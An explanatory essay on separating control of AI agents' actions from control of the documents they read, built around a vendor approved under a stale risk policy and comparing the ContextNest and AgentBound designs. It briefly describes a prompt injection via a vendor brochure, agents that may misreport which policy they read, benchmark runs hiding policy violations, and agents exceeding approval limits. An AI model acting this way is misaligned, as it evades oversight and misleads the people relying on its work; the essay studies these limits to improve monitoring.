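# Governing what AI agents do and governing what they read: whether the two can be separated

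## What it means to govern an agent's actions and to govern its knowledge

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of steps, including calls to outside tools, to complete a task such as assessing an insurance claim, issuing a refund or approving a supplier. An organisation can control an agent in two ways. Behavioural governance controls what the agent does, through rules, permissions, checks and monitoring. It covers which tools the agent may call, how much money it may commit and when a person has to agree first. Knowledge governance controls what the agent reads before it acts, including which documents and data it uses, in which version, and who approves them.

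An agent can follow every rule about its actions and still reach a wrong result because it read the wrong document. Knowledge governance should therefore be treated as separate from behavioural governance, and neither, however strict, should be relied on to replace the other.

### One pass through an agent

Suppose an employee asks an agent that approves suppliers, in ordinary language, to decide whether the company may sign with a vendor. The agent searches the company's document store and gets back the passages that best match its query. This step is called retrieval. Software places those passages in the model's context alongside its instructions, the results of earlier tool calls and stored memory. The context is all the text the model has when it decides on a next step, such as a call to the purchasing system with the vendor's name and an amount. Other software executes the call, which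 creates a contract between the company and the vendor.

Most runs repeat this cycle several times. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent's behaviour as a path through such steps, where the results of early steps become context for later ones. The same agent may take a different path when it repeats a task. An action also creates new data, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) points out. For example, a mistaken approval enters the company's records, and a later search may return it as evidence.

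In the standard form of retrieval, software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Closeness depends on topic, so a policy that the company replaced last year can score well alongside its replacement, which covers the same topic, often in nearly the same words.

### Where each kind of control acts

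Behavioural governance acts mostly between the model's decision and its effect. Permissions determine which tools the agent has. An action check, a test outside the model, allows, blocks or escalates a proposed action before it takes effect. Some actions need a person's approval, and logs keep a record for later investigation.

An organisation can also write its rules into the agent's instructions, but these work only if the model follows them. Kaptein and colleagues argue that an instruction never to email customer data without approval makes such an email less likely, whereas withholding the email tool enforces the rule because the agent then cannot send one.

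Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, sum up the field in three questions: who the agent is, what it may access, and whether this action should occur. Existing identity and permission systems handle the first two questions but do badly on the third. If an agent is authorized to issue refunds up to a set amount, the permission system will allow any refund below that amount, including one the owner would have wanted a manager to approve. The paper proposes a layer of checks that examines a proposed action and its circumstances to catch such cases before execution.

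Knowledge governance starts before an agent searches. Somebody selects the documents it can search, and somebody, preferably not the author, approves each one before it becomes available. Every revision gets its own version number, and when a new version takes effect, somebody withdraws the old one so that searches stop returning it. Otherwise the store contains a stale document, which the organisation has replaced but an agent can still retrieve. Provenance, the record of where a text came from and who wrote or approved it and when, lets an investigator reconstruct this history afterwards. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) sets out a specification for document stores based on these steps. The first author's company, PromptOwl, develops the software. The system covers the knowledge behind an action and leaves authorisation of the action to another layer.

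The two kinds of control overlap slightly, because searching is itself an action. Darapaneni and colleagues count access to data among the permissions that make up an agent's authority, along with permission to infer, use tools and act. A rule about who may open the policy folder could count as either kind of control, but a rule about which file in that folder is in force governs only knowledge, because it concerns the file and applies to every reader.

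### Secrecy and validity

Governing an agent's knowledge means deciding which documents it may see and which it may rely on. A payroll file can be accurate and current but off limits to a procurement agent. An archived risk policy may be open to every employee, but no decision should rest on it. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, lists "outdated" and "unauthorized" as separate faults of retrieved content. It also ranks a bad action based on stale content as a higher level of risk than a bad answer.

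Ordinary permissions can be used to protect secrets, but what an agent may do then depends on what it has already read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that, after reading confidential material, may not send anything outside for the rest of the session, although the same transmission would be acceptable on its own. The general method is information-flow control, in which software labels data by secrecy or trustworthiness and restricts an agent's later actions according to the labels of what it has read.

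An access list specifies who may open a document, but it can't establish whether the document is valid. That requires a record of which version someone approved and whether anything has replaced it. An organisation can handle either access or validity very well without handling the other at all. Sulpovar and colleagues, for example, work on validity and leave confidentiality to the surrounding system.

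Neither question reaches what the model learned in training. Training happens before the agent starts work, usually on text that somebody else chose, and its results sit in the model's numerical parameters. A company can withdraw a policy from its document store this afternoon, but it has no comparable way to withdraw a sentence from a finished model. Knowledge governance in the present sense stops at what the agent reads while it works. (A model may of course ignore the document in front of it and answer from training. Better documents will not cure that.)

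### A wrong approval with every action rule kept

Sulpovar and colleagues open with a hypothetical case in which a procurement agent approves a vendor under a risk policy it found in the company's knowledge base. Six months later, an auditor flags the approval because the company had revised the risk threshold a year before the agent acted. The archived policy was still in the same search index as the current one, and the search returned the archived one.

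The paper gives no figures for the case, so these are illustrative. The vendor has a risk score of 62, where a higher score means more risk. The archived policy allows scores up to 70, but the current policy allows them only up to 50. The agent retrieves the archived policy, compares 62 with 70 and approves a $40,000 contract. It has authority to approve contracts up to $100,000. Its rules require it to consult the risk policy first, and it did consult a risk policy. The log contains every step. The example also assumes that the threshold appears only in the policy document. An action check using the current threshold of 50 would have stopped the contract.

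Nothing currently stops the approval. The agent has permission to use the approval tool, the amount is under the ceiling, the required lookup took place, and the log is complete. But the approval is still wrong, because 62 is above 50.

A run is procedurally sound if the agent complied with every permission, required step and approval in its action rules. A result is substantively correct if it is right given the facts and the rules actually in force. The procurement run was procedurally sound, but its result was substantively incorrect because the approval was right under the document the agent read and wrong under the rules actually in force.

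In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) start from action control and reach the same distinction. Their proposed controller can establish whether the required evidence is present, where it came from, and whether an assessment agrees with the recorded facts. They write that it cannot establish substantive correctness and that it escalates such questions. Two of the four authors have addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in the method, so their admission of this limit deserves some weight.

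Their running example shows that facts can go out of date as well as policies. A claims agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one of $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, so the approval is no longer valid. The controller holds the payment because the new estimate has reached its log. If the estimate had only reached someone's inbox, the controller would have let the payment through, and Bhadane and colleagues accept this as a limit of the design.

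The same distinction applies outside software. John Rawls classified procedures by how they relate to the right outcome, as the *Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* summarises in its entry *Procedural justice* (2015). When one person cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, the procedure guarantees a fair division. A criminal trial also has an independent standard for the right outcome, which is to convict the guilty and acquit everyone else, but no set of rules always achieves it. In a fair lottery, the right winner is whoever the draw selects. Approving a vendor is like a trial. The current policy and the true risk score determine the right answer, but an agent can follow sound action rules and still reach the wrong one.

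Soundness of procedure and correctness of result can therefore combine in four ways, and the same vendor illustrates each of them:

| Procedure | Result | The vendor with a score of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | The agent reads the current policy and refuses. |
| Sound | Wrong | The agent reads the archived policy and approves within its authority. |
| Unsound | Right | The agent skips the required policy lookup and happens to refuse. |
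| Unsound | Wrong | The agent skips the required policy lookup and approves. |

A lucky refusal can count as a failure even if it looks harmless. According to the entry on justice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a procedure can have merits of its own, such as giving people an adequate chance to put their case, so reaching the same result another way may be objectionable. A more practical reason is that an agent relying on luck will eventually fail to refuse when it should.

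Agents often seem to get the right result by a bad procedure. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They found that 27% to 78% of the runs the benchmark scored as successes concealed some violation, depending on the model and the setting, and they called these runs "corrupt successes". No model completed more than 24% of tasks cleanly in all four attempts.

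Those figures need some care. GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, though the authors also reviewed 131 cases by hand. They counted more than broken action rules as violations, including misquoting a policy to a customer or disregarding the customer's stated preference. The judge also measured compliance against the policy in the agent's context, so an agent that faithfully applied an outdated policy would have passed. The method therefore can't detect the procurement error, although it can detect the lucky refusal.

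### Three meanings of "separable"

Whether governing actions and governing knowledge are separable depends on what one wants to separate.

An auditor wants to know whether a failure came from what the agent did or from what it read. In the procurement case, this is easy to tell if the log shows which version of the policy the agent retrieved. Other cases are less clear. For example, an agent can retrieve the current policy and misread it, in which case neither the action rules nor the document is at fault.

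A manager might want the people who own the policies to look after the document store and security engineers to run the action checks, with neither group touching the other's software. Sulpovar and colleagues assume a division of this kind. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which concerns agents that develop software, argues instead that governance rules should be part of the units of knowledge that agents read, not in an external enforcement layer. It cites a study of 2,303 context files (files written for agents to read) from 1,925 code repositories, in which only 14.5% of the files specified any security or governance constraints. The gap may well be real, but a rule added to a document is only guidance, with the weakness that Kaptein and colleagues find in prompts, unless software outside the model enforces it too.

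Someone with a budget wants to separate the benefits. Suppose that a new action check would prevent ten bad approvals a month if the document store were in good order, and also ten if it were full of stale policies. Then the value of the check does not depend on the state of the documents, and the company can decide on each control by itself. If the check would prevent ten in the orderly store and only four in the neglected one, the company has to consider both controls together. (These numbers are invented as well.)

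Whether the two can be separated may depend on what "separated" means. A mechanic can tell worn brakes from worn tyres, and different firms make them, but new brakes help much less on bald tyres. Similarly, an auditor may be able to classify each of a company's failures as a failure to govern actions or a failure to govern knowledge, even if the company cannot safely fix its action checks now and leave its documents until next year.

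## The argument that the two problems are distinct

If an action check could recognise every wrong result, an organisation could put all its effort into the check and none into governing its documents. The argument that it can't rely on the check alone is a reconstruction from several papers, none of which sets out all the steps.

### Two runs with the same history

The argument starts from what an action check receives. Kaptein and colleagues define a check as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action breaks a policy. This section sets aside the state of the organisation for now, because the main objection depends on it. The remaining inputs are the agent's identity, its path so far and the proposed action.

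Suppose an agent handles returns for a shop. It retrieves a policy that accepts returns up to 60 days after purchase, finds that a customer bought a kettle 45 days ago, and proposes to refund $80. In one situation, the 60-day policy is in force. In another, the shop replaced it last month with a 30-day policy, but nobody withdrew the old file. The agent retrieves the same text in both situations and makes the same calls in the same order.

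1. The check reaches its verdict from the history and the proposed action.
2. The history and the proposed action are identical in the two situations.
3. The check therefore gives the same verdict in both. (A check with a random element gives the same odds.)
4. The refund is right in the first situation and wrong in the second.
5. Whatever the verdict is, it is wrong in one of them.

Making the check stricter doesn't help. Suppose the 60-day policy is in force in 90 of every 100 runs with exactly this history. A check that allows every refund lets through 10 wrong ones, and a check that blocks every refund denies 90 customers their money. No rule based on the history alone makes fewer than 10 errors. The check could pass the case to a person, but that person would have to find out which policy applies from a source outside the run. The vendor approved under an archived risk policy was an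 example of the second situation.

The argument assumes that nothing in the retrieved text reveals its age. If the old file carried a "replaced" stamp, the histories would differ and a check could use that difference. But files often carry no such mark. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *StateWise* that a record can be authentic and unaltered but still out of date because the world has changed.

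Peng and colleagues study coding agents, which keep notes from one task to the next. By their definition, a bad record has caused a failure when three conditions hold: (1) the record is wrong or doesn't apply to the present task; (2) replacing it with the valid record, with everything else fixed, would change the action the agent proposes; and (3) the action the agent does propose leads to an incorrect or unsafe outcome. The old returns policy meets all three conditions at 45 days. It fails the second at 20 days, when both policies allow the refund, and at 70 days, when both forbid it. A stale policy does harm only where it and its replacement lead to different actions, which helps to explain how one can go unnoticed in a store of records for a long time.

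To see whether such failures occur in practice, Peng and colleagues examined 100 sessions between real users and coding agents. A model identified 60 chains of events in which old information seemed to lead to a later failure, and 40 of these passed a check of the cited passages and their order. The paper rightly calls these 40 candidates, because a log doesn't show what the agent would have done with the right record. None of these failures requires an attacker. Blocking the bad action leaves the old record in place, so the agent may propose the same action again.

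The idea that proper conduct can produce a wrong result is much older. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, calls cases like the criminal trial described earlier imperfect procedural justice. When a properly conducted trial convicts an innocent person, Rawls attributes the miscarriage to an unlucky combination of circumstances, not to human fault. The kettle refund differs slightly because somebody forgot to withdraw a file, but that mistake happened outside the run, and the agent broke no rule during it.

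Rawls supports only part of the argument. He shows that a procedure can reach the wrong result even when everyone follows it, but he doesn't divide the procedure into two problems. He says a theory of trials has to get the rules of evidence right along with other rules of procedure, so his "procedure" covers both what a court may rely on and how it behaves.

He does help to show what rejecting step 4 would require. A refund would have to count as right whenever the agent followed the policy it found, just as whoever wins a fair lottery is the right winner, but shops don't judge refunds that way.

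### What a monitor can enforce

The idea that a check is limited to the run it is watching comes from computer security. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or might have done in other runs.

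Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some specific bad thing must never happen. A rule qualifies only if each run can be judged by itself, no later step can undo a violation, and every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

His simplest example is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second state it blocks every message. A monitor can also enforce access control. It can't enforce a ban on information flowing from one variable to another, because whether information flows depends on the values those variables would take in other possible runs. It also can't guarantee that a customer who has paid receives the service, because it can stop the seller from doing anything else first but can't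 make the seller act.

Whether a monitor can enforce the rule "never pay a refund under a replaced policy" depends on what counts as a step. If the monitor receives only the agent's calls, two identical runs can differ in whether they comply, so no test of the run alone can express the rule. If the shop's adoption of a new policy also counts as a step, and the monitor is told about it, the rule becomes "no refund under a policy after its replacement". A monitor can enforce this version, which has the same form as the ban on sending after reading.

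Schneider's theorem shows that the difficulty lies in the monitor's input, but it doesn't by itself prove that the two problems are distinct. Schneider assumes that this input is correct and complete, and treats making it so as a separate task. Basin and colleagues (2012), who refine his framework, spell out its related assumption that the sequence of a system's actions is enough to tell whether the system complied. That assumption fails when a stale document is involved.

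A monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than the one its owner wants. Schneider notes that this has drawbacks, and that the strictest rule forbids every run. For example, a shop that pays no refunds will never pay one based on an old policy.

### Right documents and forbidden actions

Conversely, controls on what an agent reads can't catch every wrong action. Suppose the document store now contains only the 30-day policy, and a customer asks for a refund after 45 days. The agent refuses in one run, but in another the customer pleads and the agent pays. The policy permits only the refusal, but the controls on documents can't distinguish the two runs, because in both the agent read the same approved, current text before it proposed anything.

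An agent can apply the right document correctly and still do something forbidden. Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval for refunds over $200, and a customer returns a $450 coat after ten days. The returns policy entitles the customer to the money. If the agent pays without approval, it exceeds its authority, and an accurate returns policy would not have prevented that.

There is some evidence that agents often act against good information. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a study in which agents recalled a user's earlier correction and still violated it most of the time. The remedy it describes checks the agent's actions by turning each correction into a test that the agent must pass before it can finish.

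*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes checks of this type, written as short pieces of Python code that examine the details of a tool call and the state of the database. Although these checks block some of the agent's actions, they could raise the share of tasks it completed, because a forbidden action would have silently corrupted the database and left the task beyond recovery.

Peng and colleagues likewise keep an action check in a system built mainly to repair records. After the repair, the agent plans again, and an independent check examines the new plan because it can be faulty for reasons unrelated to the record. They tested the system on 150 coding cases. When the agent's stored records were corrupted, the agent was correct in 93.3% of cases with the system and 38.7% without it. The comparison tested the repair and the check together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

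### How the two kinds of failure combine

A simple probability model shows how much each kind of control can achieve alone. A document is right for a case if following it gives the correct answer, so even the old returns policy is right for a kettle returned after 20 days. Let *q* be the chance that the document governing a case is right, and let *r* be the chance that the agent follows the document, whether or not it is right. Let *d* be the chance that departing from a wrong document gives the correct answer, and assume that departing from a right one never does.

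The agent can then be right in two ways. It can follow a right document, or it can depart from a wrong one and be lucky:

P(right) = *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*d*

Take *q* = 0.90, *r* = 0.95 and *d* = 0, so that luck never helps. These numbers are illustrative. A thousand runs would divide like this:

| | Agent follows the document | Agent departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Right document | 855 right results | 45 wrong results |
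| Wrong document | 95 wrong results | 5 wrong results |

The agent's accuracy is 0.855. Perfect obedience would fix the 45 cases in which it ignored a correct document, raising accuracy to 0.90. Perfect documents would instead fix the 95 cases in which it followed a wrong one, raising accuracy to 0.95. As long as *d* is zero, stricter action controls can't raise accuracy above *q*, and better documents can't raise it above *r*.

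The failures are distinct, but the benefit of preventing one depends on how often the other occurs. Raising *r* by 0.05 adds 0.05 × *q* to accuracy, which is 4.5 percentage points when *q* is 0.90 but only 2.5 when *q* is 0.50. So a company can't work out how much accuracy it would gain from better obedience without knowing the state of its documents. With the numbers in the table, the interaction is small, because only the five runs in the last cell need both improvements. It matters much more when both controls are poor. If *q* and *r* are each 0.50, accuracy is 0.25. Perfecting one of them raises it to 0.50, and perfecting both raises it to 1.

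Stricter obedience can also make an agent right less often. If *d* is above zero, raising *r* produces a gain proportional to *q* from right documents and a loss proportional to (1 − *q*)*d* from wrong ones. The loss is larger when *q* is below *d*/(1 + *d*), which is one third for *d* = 0.5. For example, with *q* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.5, an agent that follows its documents half the time is right in 30% of cases, while one that always follows them is right in 20%.

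The size of *d* depends on the decision. If the agent can only pay or refuse, departing from a wrong policy always gives the right answer, so *d* is 1 and the threshold rises to one half. If the agent has to calculate an exact sum, *d* is probably close to zero.

Few companies would keep a store in which most of the documents were wrong. For a single question, however, it can happen overnight. If the shop shortens its return period and only the old file is in the store, *q* is zero for every return between 30 and 60 days, and a more obedient agent pays more wrong refunds. (This is no reason to want a disobedient agent, which would do worse on everything else.)

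Documents also become less reliable with time, even if nobody touches them. *ERRAND* (2026), which concerns the upkeep of agents' memory, gives a formula for this. Write *s* for the chance that a recorded fact no longer holds. If nobody rechecks the fact, *s* moves towards a long-run level *s*∞ at a rate κ:

*s*(*t* + Δ) = *s*∞ + (*s*(*t*) − *s*∞)e^(−κΔ)

Suppose a policy is certain to be right on its first day, the company never returns to a policy it has replaced (so *s*∞ is 1), and κ is 0.02 per month. After a year, the chance that the policy is still in force is e^(−0.24), or about 0.79. If *r* stays at 0.95 and *d* at zero, accuracy falls from 0.95 to about 0.75, although the agent's behavior and action rules haven't changed. This calculation somewhat overstates the fall because it counts a replaced policy as wrong even where the old and new versions agree.

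### "Act only on the current version"

One objection is that the company can add the missing condition to its action rules, so that the agent may act only on the current version of a policy. An action check runs last, so its designers can give it whatever information they like. Kaptein and colleagues provide for this with the fourth input, the state of the organisation. If that input includes a list of the policies in force, the check receives different information in the two kettle cases and can allow the first refund and block the second.

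The objection is correct about what software can do, and a company would be sensible to build such a check. But for the check to work, the company needs a register showing which version is current, someone with the authority to approve a new version and retire the old one, and a record of which version the agent read. These are the main parts of knowledge governance, and the company still has to maintain them when they are built into the check.

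The identical-histories argument then applies to the register. Two runs can have the same history and the same register, which lists the 60-day policy as current. But in the second run, management has already adopted the 30-day policy and hasn't told the person who keeps the register. The check allows both refunds, and rewriting the action rule would not help.

A company might try to avoid the register by putting the number straight into the check, as in "pay no refund after day 30", but the check will then be out of date when the return period changes again. Even a system that governs only actions therefore has to keep its own rule documents up to date. The system designed by Kaul and colleagues stores the owner's rules as signed, numbered versions and fetches the current version before each cycle of a recurring task. They acknowledge that enforcement depends entirely on the quality of those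 rules.

Knowing that a document came from a trustworthy source is also not enough. Information-flow control can keep an agent from acting on text that a stranger wrote, but it would not stop the agent from using the old returns policy, because the shop itself wrote it.

The reply has a limit, because it applies to much more than documents. An exchange rate or a customer's address can also change without leaving a trace in the run, and a check that lacks the new value will go wrong in the same way. The argument shows that rules about actions don't supply the facts they depend on, but not that policies, prices and addresses are a single problem or that one team should look after all of them.

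The reply also includes the concession that the two problems require separate functions but need not require separate software. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues propose performs both functions, because it retests an earlier approval after a change in either the policy or the agent's authority. A shop could buy one such product and have no separate system for its documents. The shop's staff would still have to decide which refunds need a manager's approval and enter the 30-day policy on the day it took effect.

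## Two published designs and what each leaves unchecked

ContextNest, a specification by Sulpovar and colleagues, governs the documents an agent reads, while AgentBound, a system proposed by Kaul and colleagues, governs the actions it takes. Neither covers what the other governs, so the vendor with a risk score of 62 can pass through either design alone, or both together.

Both papers have authors with a commercial interest. Sulpovar has a financial stake in PromptOwl, the company that owns ContextNest, while his three co-authors declare none. The software is free, but PromptOwl also offers commercial licences and cloud-hosted document collections, according to its public page, *Context Nest*. AgentBound has authors at eBay, which runs the kind of site where such agents would buy and sell.

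### ContextNest and the documents

A ContextNest store is a folder of text files. Each file has a header with its title, author, version number and status, which is either "draft" or "published". Ordinary queries return only published files. In the specification's "governed" mode, every new file starts as a draft, and only a reviewer other than its author can publish it.

Governed mode is off by default, and unless the owner turns it on, a new file counts as approved as soon as somebody creates it. PromptOwl also lists tools that let an agent create and update documents and that publish them automatically, although in the paper's own list the creation tool writes a draft. With automatic publishing, one agent could save a mistaken note about a vendor, and another could read it a minute later as approved knowledge. A company that keeps the default settings gets numbered versions and a log,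 but no review by a second reader.

Sulpovar and colleagues call a document system governed if it has six properties:

| Property | What it requires | In the vendor case |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Every version carries its author and its creation and edit times. | The auditor can see who wrote the 50-point policy, and when. |
| Version identity | Versions form one numbered sequence, and each access record points to exactly one of them. | The log shows "version 1", not just "risk policy". |
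| Integrity | A test exposes any change made after publication. | Changing the old 70 to a 50 leaves a mark. |
| Deterministic selection | The same query at the same point in the store's history returns the same versions. | Repeating the agent's query returns the same file. |
| Traceability | The log identifies exactly the versions that informed each output. | The auditor can connect the approval to a file. |
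| Temporal consistency | The system can rebuild the set of versions current at any recorded point. | The auditor can see which policy was current on the day. |

None of the six requires anyone to approve a document or the agent to read the latest version. A link can point to an earlier state of the store, and an agent that follows it will get the 70-point policy with all its records in order. Two further rules protect the vendor decision. One requires the reviewer's approval, and the other sends an ordinary link to the latest published version by default.

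That default applies only to versions of the same file. If the company saved its new policy as a separate file and left the old one published, ContextNest would treat both as current. The format has no status for a retired document, so someone would have to delete the old file or return it to draft.

The latest version may also not be in force yet. A company might publish a policy in December that takes effect in January, but the sample header in the paper has no field for an effective date. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues propose handles this better. It selects a policy version only if the version's date, transition rule and scope fit the case, and otherwise treats the case as a fault.

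### Histories, checkpoints and the audit trace

ContextNest detects tampering with hashes. A hash is a short string that a standard function, here SHA-256, computes from a text, and changing a single character of the text gives a completely different string. Each version *n* of a document gets a chain hash *h*(*n*):

*h*(*n*) = SHA-256(*h*(*n* − 1) : hash of the content : *n* : editor : time of edit)

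Each hash depends on the one before it. If someone changes the 70 in version 1 to a 50 to make the agent look at fault, the stored hashes no longer match from version 1 onwards. Backdating an edit or changing the editor's name has the same effect. Every publication also creates a checkpoint that lists all published documents with their versions and chain hashes. Each checkpoint is chained to the previous one. An auditor can use the checkpoints to rebuild the whole store as it was on a given day.

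But the formula contains no secret, so someone who can write to the whole store can change the policy, recompute every later hash and rewrite the checkpoints to match. Sulpovar and colleagues concede that a person with write access can alter both content and hashes, but still describe the chain as evidence of tampering. It is evidence only if the auditor has something to compare it with. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends leaving a checkpoint with another party.

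The audit trace records each document access, including the address, version, checkpoint, author, last edit and time. But if the vendor's score is live data from an outside service, the ordinary trace keeps only a hash of the result. The hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the score of 62 from it.

The specification therefore adds a holding area for live results. Sulpovar and colleagues write that it would let an auditor reconstruct the evidence six months later, but the default retention period is 30 days. The score would be gone by then unless the company had extended that period or somebody had deliberately kept the entry. Sulpovar and colleagues have not yet implemented the holding area.

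Even if the company has set everything up well, ContextNest can't stop an agent from acting against a policy it has read. Suppose the agent asks for the vendor risk policy and receives version 2, with its threshold of 50. It should refuse, but it could misread the threshold and approve anyway. The ContextNest paper leaves control over actions to later work, which may include storing agents' skills and permissions as approved files. The trace does let the auditor see that the agent received the right policy and then acted against it.

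### AgentBound and the action

AgentBound begins when the agent proposes to do something. It puts the proposal into a standard form, called the canonical action, such as "approve contract, this vendor, $40,000". Three authorities then judge it separately:

- The delegated authorisation sets out what the owner has permitted the agent to do.
- The behavioural constitution contains the owner's signed rules on how the agent may use that permission.
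- The site action contract defines what the action means to the service that will carry it out.

The possible verdicts are permit, review and deny, and the most restrictive one applies. In the paper's example, an advertising agent has permission to launch a campaign, but the constitution requires a review, so a person has to approve the launch. Adding an authority can therefore make the outcome stricter but never looser.

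AgentBound then issues a receipt. The agent signs the action and the decision, and the enforcement service signs the whole record, including the agent's signature. Anyone with the public keys and the rules that applied at the time can check the receipt in three stages. They verify the signatures, then retrieve the rules through the references in the receipt. In the last stage, called replay, they run the action through those rules again to see whether the verdict is the same.

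Suppose the agent has read the archived policy and proposes to approve the vendor. All three authorities permit it, because the amount is under the ceiling, the required lookup took place, and the proposal names the vendor and amount, as the purchasing system's site contract requires. AgentBound then issues a valid receipt for the wrong approval. When the auditor replays the decision six months later, the verdict is again "permit", because the original check applied its rules correctly.

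The sample receipt in the paper also lists "Constitution Version: 3", which could mislead a hurried auditor. The number identifies the owner's rules about actions, not the risk policy. None of the receipt's nine fields identifies a document that the agent read.

The owner could add a rule about the version of the risk policy, like the shop's rule about its returns policy. Kaul and colleagues intend constitutions to express roughly this kind of condition, such as required approval chains and periods when an action is forbidden. But the rule can't rely on the agent's account of what it read, since an agent that confused the versions may also misreport which one it read.

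Kaul and colleagues place prompt injection out of scope. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as a sentence in the vendor's brochure claiming that the company has already cleared it. AgentBound doesn't filter what the model reads. It can still deny an action that breaks a rule, but it can't distinguish a $40,000 approval prompted by the brochure from a legitimate one. The design also assumes that no action can bypass the enforcement service and that nobody has compromised its keys or rule store.

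The paper defines a benchmark, AgentBound-Bench, but reports no results from it. Each test would pair an action, a delegation, a constitution and a site contract with a verdict fixed in advance. The proposed measures include the share of correct verdicts and the escape rate, which is the share of violations that are executed. The paper also describes a plan to run each test with authorisation alone, with authorisation and the constitution, with authorisation and the site contract, and with all three, to measure what each contributes.

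Even a perfect score would not solve the vendor problem. The four inputs don't include the documents the agent read, so under the rules above the fixed verdict for the vendor would be "permit", and the benchmark would count the wrong approval as correct.

### What a receipt can settle

Other designs put more into the receipt. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions, requires each receipt to contain the context accumulated by the time of the decision. If that includes the text of the archived policy, the auditor can find the 70 in the receipt, but still needs the company's version history to learn that it was out of date.

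A receipt's reliability also depends on the computer that produced it. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising agents on a local machine, copies the policy's fingerprint from the record made at the time of the decision, because the policy file may have changed since. The paper acknowledges that its receipts can't independently prove that the machine was honest or performed the steps in the stated order.

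A correct citation also doesn't show that the agent understood the source. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built receipts that connect each claim in an agent's answer to an exact passage, the version of its source and the run that produced the claim. Their checker caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to substitute a claim, passage or run from elsewhere. A separate test checks whether the passage supports the claim. The simplest version of that test passes a claim if at least half its words appear in the passage, and it accepted all 16 claims that the researchers wrote to fool it.

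On 20 further cases, the word test accepted 8 of 11 unsupported claims. A stricter rule that also compared numbers and names and looked for contradictions accepted none, but the cases were few and the researchers chose them. On 384 pairs that independent judges had labelled, a rule that looks for conflicts still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims. The vendor case needs the stricter kind of test because the claim "A vendor scoring 62 meets the risk policy" shares most of its words with a policy that forbids such a vendor.

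Zhao starts with a claim an organisation wants to make and asks which records would settle it. The claim has to name a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. Suppose a company claims that every vendor its agent approved in March met the risk policy then in force. One proven violation contradicts the claim. The claim is supported only if there is evidence that the records cover every approval and that each approval complied. Otherwise, it is undecidable.

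AgentBound's receipts alone can't settle this claim, because they don't show which risk policy was in force or what the vendor scored. ContextNest's history supplies the policy. The policy and a reliable record of the score together contradict the claim, since 62 is above 50.

Supporting the claim would be harder, because signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log but can't reveal an approval that nobody recorded. The auditor would have to compare the receipts with a list that the agent doesn't write, such as the purchasing system's list of contracts. Zhao also recommends a shared identifier for each action across logs. In the vendor case, it would link the record of access to the risk policy with the approval that followed.

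### The vendor under both designs

Using the two designs side by side without connecting them fixes the original error, but neither checks whether the agent's decision follows the policy. ContextNest supplies the 50-point policy, and AgentBound confirms that a lookup took place. If the agent reads "50" and still approves the vendor, the contract goes through even though both systems worked as designed.

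Some software already partly connects what an agent may do to what it has read. Clyra AI's *contextspec v1*, which documents a tool that checks agents' actions, describes a gate that can require evidence of the agent's context and limit its age. The signed record can include a fingerprint of that context. But an age limit is a weak test of validity, because a three-year-old policy may still be in force and one from last week may already have been replaced.

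The joined system needs two rules to stop the vendor approval. The version rule denies the approval unless ContextNest's trace shows that the agent read the current risk policy. The threshold rule compares the vendor's score with the limit in that policy. This rule requires the company to store the limit as a number that software can read, and the score to come from somewhere other than the agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a suitable arrangement, in which outside sources sign the facts and a fixed policy tests them.

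The table shows what happens to several faults. It assumes that AgentBound on its own has neither rule, and that ContextNest is in governed mode with the new policy saved as a new version of the old file.

| Fault | ContextNest alone | AgentBound alone | Both, with the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The archived policy is still in storage. | Agent gets the current policy | Contract goes through | Agent gets the current policy |
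| The agent reads "50" and approves a score of 62. | Contract goes through | Contract goes through | Stopped |
| The agent approves $140,000 on its own. | Contract goes through | Stopped | Stopped |
| A brochure persuades the agent to approve. | Contract goes through | Contract goes through | Stopped |
| The current policy has "80" where management decided on 50. | Contract goes through | Contract goes through | Contract goes through |
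| The risk service reports 42 instead of 62. | Contract goes through | Contract goes through | Contract goes through |

The mistaken "80" is the most awkward case. The policy's author mistypes the number, the reviewer misses it, and ContextNest publishes the file with a valid history. The agent reads the policy correctly, the threshold rule takes its limit from the same file, and AgentBound signs a receipt that will replay perfectly. Sulpovar and colleagues expressly state that their design does not defend against a reviewer who approves misinformation, and they leave that problem to the company's review process.

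Taking the limit from the policy file keeps the two controls consistent, but any mistake in the file then affects both. If a second person had copied the limit from the meeting minutes into AgentBound's constitution, the mismatch between 50 and 80 could have exposed the error. Somebody would have to update this second number whenever the policy changes, but for a limit that changes once a year and controls large contracts, the duplicate is probably worth keeping.

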